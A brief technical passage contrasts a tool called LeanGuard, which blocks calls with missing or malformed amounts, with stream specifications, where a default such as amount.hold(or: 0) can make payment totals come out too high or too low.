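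LeanGuard blocks a call if the amount is missing or malformed, whereas in a stream specification the result depends on how the author wrote the equation. For example, with `amount.hold(or: 0)`, a payment without an amount would count as the last amount received, or as zero if none had arrived yet, so the total could be too high or too low.
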